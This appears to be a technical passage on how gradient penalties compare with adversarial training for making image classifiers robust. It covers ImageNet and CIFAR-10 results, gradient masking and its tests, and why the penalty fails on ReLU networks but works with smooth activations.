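| Training on ImageNet | Clean images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| PGD-3 at 4/255 | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

An attack of 1/255 makes the ordinary network misclassify every image. The penalised network, though trained only on clean images, still classifies more than half correctly at 4/255, where its robust accuracy is 92% of the baseline's. The gap between the penalised network and the baseline is 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. It grows faster than the perturbation, which is consistent with linearisation error.

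A stronger penalty closes only part of the gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the penalised network further with several weightings, and got the highest robust accuracy with 0.6 on the clean loss and 1.4 on the penalty. In the first-order calculation, these weights correspond to an attack of 9.3/255. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose by 0.9 points to 52.48%, still 3.64 points below the baseline, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. No other weighting did better, so the rest of the gap probably comes from something that a smaller gradient at the clean image does not fix.

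Penalising the gradient at a different point had a larger effect. Penalising it at images that PGD had already perturbed gave a robust accuracy of 56.49%, slightly above the baseline's 56.12%. However, this network was the baseline trained for one more pass, so most of its robustness was there before the penalty. Penalising the gradient at images with random noise raised the original penalised network's robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%.

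Gradient size also helps predict which images an attack can break. In a publicly available, adversarially trained Swin-B, the gradient's ℓ1 norm averaged 10.96 on images that survived a ten-step PGD attack and 75.90 on images that did not. This does not show that large gradients caused the failures, because the cross-entropy's gradient is automatically larger where the network is unsure or already wrong, and those images are also the easiest to attack.

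### Sizes above 4/255

For larger perturbations on ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues switched to PGD with 100 steps, because AutoAttack would have taken too long at so many sizes. The accuracy gap between the penalty and adversarial training widened with perturbation size but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255. Below 12/255, the penalised network's accuracy was always at least two orders of magnitude above the 0.1% chance level for a thousand classes, or at least about 10%.

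The 10-point limit is less impressive at large perturbation sizes, where both networks' accuracies approach zero. Once the baseline's accuracy is below 10%, the penalised network cannot trail it by more than 10 points. The attack is also weaker than AutoAttack. At 4/255, the penalised network kept about 54% accuracy under PGD-100 but 51.58% under AutoAttack, so its accuracy at larger sizes is probably overstated too.

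On CIFAR-10, the same researchers tested a PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network with 18 layers, using AutoAttack at 8/255. The penalty gave 77.74% accuracy on clean images and 39.60% under attack, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for PGD-3 training. The penalised network was 2.45 points less robust but almost 8 points more accurate on clean images. At face value, this is a much better result at 8/255 than Finlay and Oberman's.

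### How good are the baselines?

On ImageNet, the baseline at every perturbation size was the same adversarially trained network, which had trained only on attacks of 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 might be larger if the baseline had trained on smaller attacks. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 experiment, the network trained on attacks of 2/255 had an error rate 6 points lower at 2/255 than the one trained on attacks of 8/255. The mismatch on ImageNet is smaller, but even a fraction of those 6 points would be large compared with gaps of 0.42 and 1.18.

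The same problem affects the comparison at large perturbation sizes. A baseline trained on attacks of 4/255 is poorly suited to attacks of 16/255 or 32/255, and the comparison includes no network trained for those sizes. In Finlay and Oberman's experiments on CIFAR-10, training at 8/255 instead of 2/255 reduced the error at 8/255 by 7.9 points.

The ImageNet baseline is strong at 4/255. Its 56.12% almost equals the 56.16% of the publicly available Swin-B, which uses the recipe that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues call the state of the art. The larger Swin-L, trained with the same recipe, reaches 59.56%. The penalised Swin-B is 8 points below Swin-L, but part of that difference is due to network size.

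The CIFAR-10 baseline is weak by comparison. RobustBench lists two networks from 2020 that use the same PreActResNet-18 architecture and were trained with fast adversarial training, which uses a single attack step. They reach 43.21% and 43.93% under AutoAttack at 8/255, with clean accuracies of 83.34% and 79.84%. Both are more robust than the three-step baseline and at least 10 points more accurate on clean images. They also beat the penalised network on both measures, including clean accuracy, where it had outperformed the three-step baseline.

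The results table labels the CIFAR-10 baseline as trained at 4/255, half the size of the test attack. The ImageNet label is identical, so this may be a copying error. Networks trained on smaller attacks usually keep more of their clean accuracy, as Finlay and Oberman's did, so a clean accuracy of 69.81% is surprisingly low for training at 4/255.

The penalty's 39.60% is far below the results of the best CIFAR-10 defences. On RobustBench, the best ResNet-18 trained without additional images reaches 52.48%, and the best PreActResNet-18 reaches 58.50% after training with 100 million synthetic images. The overall leader in April 2026, a much larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images, reached 73.71%. All of these networks benefited from years of work on recipes for adversarial training. It is unclear how much of the 13-point difference from the best ResNet-18 would remain if researchers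 put similar effort into the gradient penalty.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a similar dependence on perturbation size for a different method, which constructs adversarial examples directly from a network's weights using an expansion of the network around each input. Like the gradient penalty, this method relies on an approximation that is accurate only near the input. Networks trained this way were as robust as those from 40-step PGD training for relative ℓ2 perturbation sizes up to 0.012, and as robust as those from three-step training for sizes up to 0.02. Multi-step training did better above these sizes. (A relative size normally means the length of the change divided by the length of the input.)

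### How curved are the trained networks?

Finlay and Oberman's measurements suggest that their finite-difference penalty makes the loss more nearly linear well beyond its step of 0.01. They estimated the worst-case linearisation error, ω, for CIFAR-10 networks. At a Euclidean distance of 1.0, a hundred times the step, ω was 3.13 for the ordinary network and 0.05 for the network with an ℓ2 penalty and λ = 1. Changing every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 4.6/255 moves it a distance of 1.0.

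The ratio of this error to the gradient measures how much the approximation improved. The gradient's average ℓ2 norm fell from 3.05 to 0.35. At a distance of 1.0, the error was therefore as large as the average first-order term in the ordinary network, but only a seventh of that term in the penalised network. With the weaker penalty, λ = 0.1, the loss stayed close to linear over a shorter distance. At a distance of 0.5, ω was 0.08, about a quarter of the first-order term, but at 1.0 it was 0.50, almost as large as the first-order term of 0.58.

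These estimates come from sampled changes, and an attacker may find worse ones. For the ℓ1-penalised network with λ = 1, Finlay and Oberman estimated an upper bound of 55.30% on the error at 8/255, but their attacks achieved 58.69%.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the curvature of their Swin networks directly. The table below gives averages over ImageNet images. Normalised curvature is again the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue divided by the gradient's norm. To measure the linearity error, they took two random perturbations of up to 4/255 and a random point on the line between them. The error is the squared difference between the loss at that point and the linear interpolation of the losses at the two ends.

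| Training on ImageNet | ℓ2 norm of gradient | Norm of Hessian | Normalised curvature | Linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ | 3.55 × 10⁻³ |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PGD-3 at 4/255 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

In this network, the penalty reduced the gradient about 90-fold and the Hessian about a million-fold, even though it contains no term for curvature and exact double backpropagation lacks the side effect on curvature that finite differences have. The distance over which the gradient is informative therefore became several thousand times longer. If the curvature had stayed the same, this distance would have shrunk along with the gradient.

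At the clean image, the penalised network is about as close to linear as the adversarially trained one. But the linearity error, which depends on points up to 4/255 away, is 2.3 times as large with the penalty as with adversarial training. This error is squared, so the typical deviation from a straight line is about 1.5 times as large. The test uses random perturbations, so it may miss the directions that an attacker would choose.

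### Why the worst-case bound is too pessimistic

The curvature term can equal the first-order term at a distance of 2 divided by the normalised curvature. For the penalised Swin-B, this break-even distance is 2/2.15, or 0.93. An ImageNet image of the usual size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, so an attack that changes each one by 4/255 has a Euclidean length of 6.1, which is 6.5 times the break-even distance. Changing every coordinate by about 0.6/255 is enough to reach the break-even distance.

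These numbers are correct only if the researchers measured curvature on pixel values between 0 and 1. The paper does not state the units, and its training formula uses pixel values divided by 0.225. If the curvature measurements also use that scale, the break-even distance is only 0.21 in ordinary pixel units. The attack would then be 29 times that distance, and break-even would come at about 0.14/255.

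The distance guaranteed by the previous section's formula is similarly short. A network always classifies an image correctly while its cross-entropy is below log 2, so the gap Δ between the clean loss and the threshold is at most 0.693. With this maximum gap and the penalised network's average gradient and Hessian norms, the formula gives a guaranteed Euclidean distance of 0.99. That covers a change of 0.65/255 in every coordinate, under the more favourable choice of units. In the experiment, the network still classified more than half of all images correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255.

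One reason for this large discrepancy is that the defence does not necessarily fail at break-even. Break-even marks where the curvature term might overtake the first-order term, but both terms are much smaller after training with the penalty. An attack succeeds only when the total change moves the image across a decision boundary.

The bound also assumes that the whole attack follows the direction of greatest curvature. An ℓ∞ attack is long because it makes a small change in each of 150,528 coordinates, so it could point exactly along the most curved direction only if that direction weighted every coordinate equally. The direction's ℓ1 norm would then be 388 times its ℓ2 norm. For the gradients of adversarially trained Swin-B networks, the ratio is only about 120, judging by the separate averages that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report for the two norms. If the most curved direction is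 about as uneven as the gradient, an attack of 4/255 can move at most 1.9 along it, not 6.1. Because the curvature term depends on the square of the distance, this alone reduces that direction's contribution to about a tenth of what the bound assumes. Other directions also contribute, but the largest eigenvalue overstates their curvature.

Using the mean Hessian norm also contributes to the pessimism. The penalised network's norm has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 3.25, so a few images with very curved losses must raise the mean. Each of those images counts as at most one failure in robust accuracy, however curved its loss is.

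However, a valid bound needs the highest curvature anywhere within reach of the attack, and the table gives the curvature only at the clean image, where it may be lower. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack of 4/255 on 1,000 images and measured the loss, gradient and curvature along the straight line from each clean image to its attacked version. The penalised and adversarially trained networks start with similar gradients and curvature. A short way from the clean image, the penalised network's curvature rises sharply compared with that of the adversarially trained network, and its gradient and loss then grow faster too. Its loss is lower than the adversarially trained network's very close to the clean image and higher further out.

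## Can a small gradient hide adversarial examples nearby?

A network can have an almost zero gradient at an image and still misclassify inputs very close to it. The gradient penalty is then close to zero even though the loss rises steeply a short distance away, which is the extreme case of the objection about perturbation size. A small gradient also makes the usual robustness tests less reliable, because most attacks follow the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term gradient masking for a defence that leaves an attacker without useful gradients. A network with such a defence can do well under PGD and fail under an attack that needs no gradients. Networks trained with a gradient penalty have mostly passed the tests for masking, but these tests cannot prove that no adversarial inputs remain.

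### Multiplying the logits by ten

The linear classifier from the section on linearisation error had a margin of 4, and the worst ℓ∞ attack lowered that margin by 200 per unit of perturbation. Doubling its logits reduced the gradient of the loss 27-fold without moving the decision boundary. Multiplying them by ten has a far larger effect:

| | Original classifier | Logits multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
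| Margin on the clean image | 4 | 40 |
| Fall in margin per unit of perturbation | 200 | 2,000 |
| Slope of the loss at the clean image | 3.6 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Loss at 4/255 | 0.352 | 0.0002 |
| Loss at 8/255 | 2.37 | 22.7 |
| Perturbation that changes the class | 0.02 (5.1/255) | 0.02 (5.1/255) |

The gradient penalty at this image would be almost zero for the second classifier. Its loss stays near zero until just before the boundary and then rises by almost 8 per brightness step.

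A tiny gradient does not stop every attack. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so a value of 10⁻¹⁴ works as well as one of 3.6, provided the computer can represent it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) points out that when the correct class has a probability very close to one, finite-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

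Small gradients hid nearby adversarial examples in a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An improved version of PGD, run on the cross-entropy loss, reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Almost every coordinate of the network's gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions, made ordinary PGD much more effective.

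Whether a gradient penalty would encourage a network to inflate its logits in this way depends on the network's training errors. Suppose the original classifier also misclassifies some images, each with a margin of −1. The slope of the loss at these images is 146, and multiplying the logits by ten raises it to 2,000. If 1% of training images are like this and the rest have a margin of 4, the average slope rises from 5 to 20, so the penalty discourages the change. With an error rate below about 0.2%, the average slope would fall instead. If a network classifies its whole training set correctly by a good margin, inflating the logits would lower both its clean loss and its penalty.

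Some training recipes also discourage very large logits. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, for example, used label smoothing, which trains a network towards a probability somewhat below one for the correct class.

### The gap between the current loss and a mistake

Finlay and Oberman explain one form of masking with a simpler version of their robustness bound. Let L be the largest gradient norm of the loss anywhere, not only at the data points, and let ℓ₀ again be the loss below which the network is always correct. An attacker then needs a perturbation of size at least

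(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / L.

A smaller gradient therefore helps only if the gap in the numerator stays large. Their example is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in the 2015 paper where they criticised double backpropagation. Defensive distillation trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier network and divides the logits by a number called the temperature.

A high temperature pushes all the class probabilities towards equality. With a temperature of 100, the linear classifier's margin is 0.04 and the slope of its loss falls from 3.6 to 0.98. But the clean loss rises to 0.673, so its gap from 0.693, the loss at which the class changes, shrinks from 0.675 to 0.020. The class still flips at a perturbation of 0.02.

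A low temperature does the opposite. A temperature of 0.1, for example, multiplies the logits by ten. The gap reaches its maximum and the gradient at the clean image is tiny, but L grows to 2,000, so the guaranteed distance falls from 0.86/255 to 0.09/255. Distilled networks have this problem in practice because the defence uses a high temperature during training and lowers it afterwards, which leaves the logits very large.

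Finlay and Oberman write that the guaranteed distance approaches zero in both cases. In the linear example, it does so only at low temperatures. At high temperatures, the gap and L shrink in proportion, so the guaranteed distance levels off at 0.01, half the true distance.

The gap also matters for images that a network already misclassifies, where it is usually negative and a small gradient gives no protection. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that gradients on misclassified clean images were mostly large in their adversarially trained Swin Transformer, but many were small in the penalised network. A low average gradient on a test set can therefore come partly from images on which the network has no robustness.

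### Near-zero gradients in an ordinary network

Even a network without any defence can have tiny gradients at some images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images for a publicly available ResNet-50 with ordinary training. The mean was 3,013. On the 0.25% of images (about 25) where a ten-step PGD attack failed, the mean was 0.030, about 100,000 times smaller.

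AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%, so it found adversarial versions of those images too. The likely explanation is that the network was extremely confident about them, so the cross-entropy was nearly flat there, as in the example with logits multiplied by ten.

Gradient size can be a misleading measure of robustness. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 39.98% accuracy under the same PGD attack and 34.96% under the stronger AutoAttack, so most of the images that survived PGD also survived AutoAttack. Yet the mean gradient norm on the PGD survivors was 11.78, almost 400 times the norm on the ordinary network's survivors. Within one network, images with smaller gradients are often more robust, but there is no gradient norm below which an image is safe.

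### Why researchers came to distrust small gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist attackers with full access to the network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, where the defence's own design makes the gradients useless. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

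One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so the gradient with respect to the original value no longer exists. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of size 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding in the forward pass but computed gradients with a smooth approximation of it, and accuracy fell to 0%.

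None of the nine defences was a gradient penalty. A penalty adds no rounding or randomness to a network, so the network would have to learn to mask its gradients during training, as networks can in single-step adversarial training. The results for the seven defences are therefore not direct evidence against gradient penalties, but they show why accuracy under gradient-based attacks is poor evidence of robustness when a defence works by shrinking gradients. Finlay and Oberman write that researchers now treat methods based on small gradients with "a healthy dose of skepticism".

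*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example in which the gradient penalty would fail completely. A staircase function rounds each colour value to one of 255 levels before it reaches the network. The network behaves almost exactly as it would without the rounding, but its input gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty would be zero as well. Replacing the vertical jumps with steep ramps makes the function continuous and hardly changes the result, since a random point rarely falls on a ramp if the ramps are narrow.

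Goodfellow was criticising CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from gradients sampled at random points around an image. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses logits, which avoids the flat part of the cross-entropy, and that sampling many nearby points will probably reach beyond a small masked region. This reply addresses inflated logits better than the staircase, because the staircase is flat almost everywhere.

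Finlay and Oberman estimate L by the same sampling method, so the criticism applies to that estimate. Their estimate of the linearisation error ω is less vulnerable to it because it compares actual losses, so it can detect a rise across a step.

### What the first tests of the penalty showed

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested gradient penalties before these results appeared. They measured accuracy against two one-step attacks, FGSM and a version of it that targets a chosen wrong class. For each attack, they made adversarial examples from four networks (undefended, distilled, adversarially trained and gradient-penalised) and tested each set on all four.

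The results are better evidence against gradient masking than for robustness. Adversarial examples made from the penalised network's gradients fooled all four networks, whereas uninformative gradients should have produced weak examples. FGSM examples made from distilled networks rarely fooled any network on MNIST and notMNIST, because the gradients had rounded to zero and the attack had left the images unchanged. The distilled networks' apparent robustness disappeared when Ross and Doshi-Velez attacked them with examples made from other networks.

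These tests could not show how robust the penalised networks were to a determined attacker. One-step attacks are weak, and even they seemed to succeed when the attacker had access to the penalised network. Ross and Doshi-Velez did not report accuracy for two stronger attacks, because these often changed an image so much that it looked like a different digit. Instead, they asked 11 people to label the altered images. On house numbers, people chose the attacker's target class for 46.3% of the images made from penalised networks and 40.0% of those made from undefended ones. On handwritten digits, the shares were 16.4% and 2.0%. These results suggest that an attacker had to change visible features of the digit to fool a penalised network, but they do not measure robust accuracy at any perturbation size.

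### Tests that can detect masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients work better than attacks with it.
- Attacks of unlimited size do not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- Larger perturbations do not make attacks more successful.

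Each of these should be impossible if the gradient-based attack is working properly. An attacker allowed unlimited perturbations, for example, can turn every image into the same grey square.

Finlay and Oberman attacked their networks with PGD and three methods that can get around masking. The Boundary attack uses no gradients, the LogBarrier attack does not depend only on the loss close to the image, and the Carlini-Wagner attack uses a loss based on the decision boundary. PGD found the smallest successful change on most images, but one of the other three found a smaller one on what Finlay and Oberman call a significant portion. They do not report the exact share or how much smaller the changes were. They compute robust accuracy from the best attack on each image, so PGD's failures do not inflate it.

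Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a longer series of checks on their penalised Swin-B at 4/255:

| Check | Expected result with masking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack instead of PGD-100 | Accuracy collapses | 51.58% instead of 54% |
| PGD-100 examples transferred from the adversarially trained network | Lower accuracy than under the direct attack | 63.59%, against 54% |
| 200 iterations instead of 100 in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | Attacks keep improving | 0.02 points more successful |
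| Additional attacks with other losses | Accuracy falls further | 0.08 points more successful |
| Larger perturbations | Accuracy levels off above zero | Falls smoothly towards zero |

The AutoAttack result is the most informative because its four attacks fail for different reasons. One maximises the cross-entropy. Another uses a loss that divides the margin by a difference between logits, so multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change the loss. A third looks for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random with up to 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein found that on one masked network, using the cross-entropy attack alone overestimated robust accuracy by 89 points. The drop for the penalised Swin-B is much smaller, at about 2.4 points.

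Adversarially trained networks also lose some accuracy when AutoAttack replaces PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalised network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fell from 46.66% under 50-step PGD with five random starts to 39.60% under AutoAttack, a drop of 7.06 points. Their adversarially trained network fell from 48.85% to 42.05%, a drop of 6.80. Accuracy under PGD alone overstated the robustness of both networks, but by only 0.26 points more for the penalised one.

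The transfer test is weaker evidence. It shows that an attacker does better with the penalised network's own gradients than with those of one other network, but both attacks could still miss the same adversarial examples.

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran similar checks on CIFAR-10 networks trained with a related penalty, which acts on the derivatives of all the logits instead of the loss. At the strongest setting, accuracy at 8/255 was 13% under PGD, 22% under a gradient-free attack and 10% under AutoAttack. The gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD, and PGD with unlimited perturbations always succeeded, so there was no clear sign of masking. But the networks had little robustness, and their clean accuracy was only 63.5%. In contrast, the published defence Adversarial Interpolation showed signs of masking. Its accuracy was 73.5% under PGD but 39% under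 AutoAttack, and PGD with unlimited perturbations still failed on 4% of images.

Gomes also found that in masked networks the loss often rises sharply next to the image and then drops along the gradient. This masking comes with a large gradient, so a gradient penalty should suppress it. A penalty could instead encourage masking in which the loss is flat at the image and steep further out. The penalised Swin-B has a mild form of this, since its gradient grows faster than the adversarially trained network's as an attack moves away from the image. But the attacks still find the rise in loss, so the rise makes the network less robust and still shows up in the measurements.

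### What the tests leave unproved

Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there is none. They also warn that their five signs of masking may not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test. They argue from work on randomised defences that a network can pass it and still depend on masking.

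Croce and Hein likewise offer AutoAttack as a minimal test. Some evidence suggests that it is nearly as strong as the best known attacks on networks without gradient masking. On an adversarially trained network by Qin and colleagues, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 52.84%, and a PGD attack with 180 restarts, which needs much more computation, gave 52.81%. No comparable search has been done on networks trained with a gradient penalty. Athalye and colleagues recommend designing an attack specifically for any new defence, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues rely on the variety of attacks in AutoAttack instead of designing one for the gradient penalty.

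Finlay and Oberman obtained certificates, but for a classifier modified by randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If one answer is common enough, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation within a certain Euclidean distance can change it, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier trained with an ℓ2 penalty at λ = 1 had a certified accuracy of 53% at a distance of 0.25 and 37% at 0.5, compared with 10% and 8% for a smoothed version of the undefended network.

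At a distance of 1.0, certified accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. A distance of 0.25 corresponds to changing every coordinate by only about 1.15/255. The guarantee covers the vote over noisy copies, not the penalised network's answer to a single image.

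## Why did the penalty fail on ReLU networks and work on smooth ones?

The best results for the gradient penalty come from a Swin Transformer, which has smooth activations, while earlier experiments, including those of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and of Finlay and Oberman, used ReLU. In a controlled test on a ResNet-50, replacing ReLU with a smooth activation raised the penalised network's robust accuracy at 4/255 from about 7% to 30%. This is probably because training on an exact gradient penalty uses the activation function's second derivative, which for ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink. ReLU networks can still gain robustness from weaker penalties, or from penalties estimated over a finite step.

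### The derivative that training needs

Gradient descent lowers the penalty by changing the weights, so it needs to know how the input gradient changes with each weight. For a squared ℓ2 penalty, with g for the input gradient and θ for any one weight, the derivative is

∂‖g‖²/∂θ = 2 g · ∂g/∂θ.

The last factor is a mixed derivative, in which the loss is differentiated once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weight. The input gradient already contains the slope of every activation function, so differentiating it again brings in the activation's second derivative.

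A single hidden unit shows what goes missing. Let f(x) = a·ReLU(wx + b), where b is the bias, and penalise the squared slope of f. The kink is at x = −b/w, so changing b moves it. The squared slope is

a²w² if wx + b > 0, and 0 if wx + b < 0.

On either side of the kink, the penalty does not depend on b, so its derivative with respect to b is zero. Gradient descent can reduce the penalty by shrinking a and w, but the penalty's gradient does not indicate which way to move the kink.

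Now replace ReLU with softplus, log(1 + e^z), whose slope is the sigmoid function. Writing σ for the sigmoid of wx + b, the squared slope is a²w²σ², and its derivative with respect to b is

2a²w²σ²(1 − σ).

This derivative is positive for every x. At wx + b = 0, where ReLU has its kink, σ is one half and the derivative is a²w²/4. Integrating the derivative over all b gives a²w², the height of the jump in the ReLU penalty. Softplus spreads this change over a range of biases, whereas ReLU concentrates it at a single point that a training input almost never hits.

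Smoothness also helps when an input lies just on the flat side of the bend. A softplus unit still has some slope there, so the penalty reflects the steeper region nearby, whereas the ReLU penalty is zero until the input crosses the bend.

### Why averaging over images does not restore the missing term

Training uses the average penalty over many inputs, and this average does depend on b. With a = 1, w = 10, b = −5 and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unit is on for inputs above 0.5, so the average penalty is 50. Raising b to −4.9 moves the kink to 0.49 and raises the average penalty to 51, so the true derivative with respect to b is 10. But software differentiates the penalty at each input separately and averages the results, and for b these are all zero. The software also gets the derivative with respect to w wrong, giving 10 instead of 15.

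*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) derived the corresponding formulas for deep networks. In each layer, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the biases contains a term with the activation's second derivative, which is zero for ReLU. The remaining derivatives jump whenever a unit switches on or off, which could make training unstable. Etmann argued that these jumps matter little in practice because training averages over a batch of examples. In a small network fitted to a sine curve, averaging over 256 points made the derivatives look almost smooth. Averaging cannot restore the second-derivative term, however, because it is missing from every example.

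More recent evidence that the missing term can ruin training comes from physics. In *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning*, Rowan (2025) trained networks with 50 hidden units to solve a one-dimensional differential equation. The training objective contained half the squared input gradient of the network's output, averaged over the inputs, so it was closely related to a gradient penalty. A ReLU network gave a jagged, inaccurate solution, although it fitted the correct solution well when trained on it directly. When training started from the correct solution, the network drifted to the same inaccurate one.

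Rowan traced the failure to automatic differentiation, which omits the contribution of ReLU's kinks. Squaring the ReLU, which makes its slope continuous, worked as well as using a standard smooth activation. Keeping ReLU but estimating the weight derivatives from small changes in each weight also gave an accurate solution. This second result is strong evidence for the explanation because the network and the objective stayed the same. But the method is impractical for an image classifier because every weight needs its own evaluations of the loss.

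### Penalising the loss instead of the output

The one-unit calculation penalises the slope of the network's output. Etmann also showed that a penalty on the gradient of the loss does have a nonzero derivative with respect to the biases of a ReLU network, because the slope of the loss depends on how confident the network is.

This derivative can point the wrong way. Suppose f is the margin of a two-class classifier with the cross-entropy loss log(1 + e^−f), and p is the probability of the correct class. When the unit is on, the squared gradient of the loss is (1 − p)²a²w², and its derivative with respect to b is −2a³w²p(1 − p)². With a = 1, w = 10 and wx + b = 0.1, the penalty is 22.6 and the derivative is −23.7. Gradient descent therefore raises b, which makes the classifier more confident. Lowering b by slightly more than 0.1 would switch the unit off and reduce the penalty to zero, but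 the derivative does not reflect this.

Switching off this one unit would not make the classifier robust, because the kink would still be right next to the input. The example shows only that the computed derivative poorly predicts how the penalty changes. With a smooth activation, the derivative includes both the change in confidence and the change in the unit's slope.

### The controlled comparison on ResNet-50

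To test the effect of the activation function, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and replaced every ReLU with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. The swap reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned the networks for three passes through the data. They fine-tuned the original ReLU network in the same way, with the same random seed.

They then trained one copy of each network with the gradient penalty and another on three-step PGD attacks, each for 50 passes, half as many as for the Swin Transformer. The penalty and the clean loss had equal weights, which to first order corresponds to an attack of 4/255. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, used fixed statistics throughout so it would not interfere with the comparison. The table gives accuracies in percent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

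| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | PGD-3 training: clean | PGD-3 training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU adds 23.2 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only 1.0 with adversarial training. With either smooth activation, the penalised network's robust accuracy is within 3 points of the adversarially trained network's, and its accuracy on clean images is slightly higher.

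The penalised ReLU network's clean accuracy is only 16.94%, which suggests that training failed rather than that the linearisation error was large. A large linearisation error would more likely produce a network that does well on clean images, has small gradients there and fails under attack. Of the clean images it classifies correctly, the ReLU network still classifies 40% correctly under attack, compared with 50% for the GELU network. The ReLU network's images are probably easier than average, so this comparison overstates its relative robustness. Clean accuracy would be expected to fall in this way if training could reduce the penalty only by shrinking weights that the classifier needs.

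The adversarially trained ReLU network reaches 31.60%, so a ReLU ResNet-50 can be robust. It can also have small gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average ℓ1 gradient norm of 56.82 for a publicly available, adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 53 times smaller than for the ordinary one. Weights with a low penalty and reasonable accuracy therefore exist, but training with the penalty did not reach them. Rowan's ReLU network failed in the same way. It could represent the correct solution, but training produced a different one.

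The comparison separates the effect of the activation from that of the architecture, the optimiser and most of the pretraining, but it does not prove that the missing second derivative caused the failure. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is not guaranteed to work when the penalised gradient is not differentiable, but they did not test this separately. They also report only one penalty strength for ReLU, so a weaker penalty might have given a better network. A more direct test would keep ReLU in the network and use a smooth function's second derivative only when computing the weight updates.

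Smooth activations make the penalty competitive with adversarial training, but they do not explain the Swin Transformer's high robust accuracy. Its larger network and longer training improve both methods. The penalised Swin-B is 21.6 points more robust than the penalised GELU ResNet-50, and with adversarial training the difference between the two architectures is 23.5 points.

### The optimiser and the warm-up

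Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that, at the penalty weights needed to match adversarial training, performance also collapsed on smooth networks trained with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high an initial learning rate. They give no accuracies for these failed runs, so the size of each effect is unknown.

The likely reason is the size of the penalty at the start of training. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the average gradient norm of 3,013 multiplied by 4/255 gives a penalty of at least 47. Guessing at random among a thousand classes gives a cross-entropy of only 6.9, so the penalty dominates the first updates. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same calculation gives about 0.9. A learning rate that suits the end of training could therefore be far too high at the beginning.

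An adaptive optimiser such as Adam reduces this problem by scaling each weight's updates according to the size of its recent gradients, so the updates stay similar in size while the penalty shrinks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and increased the weight of the penalty linearly over the first five passes through the data.

They also used warm-up, starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually. They recommend starting at 10⁻⁵, which is low relative to peak rates of around 10⁻³, although their published settings for ResNet-50 list 10⁻⁶. The penalised Swin Transformer started at 10⁻⁵, ten times the starting rate of the adversarially trained baseline, but its peak rate was half the baseline's.

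These conditions may also explain earlier failures, because adding a strong penalty to a standard training recipe could have made training collapse even with a smooth activation.

### ReLU networks that did become more robust

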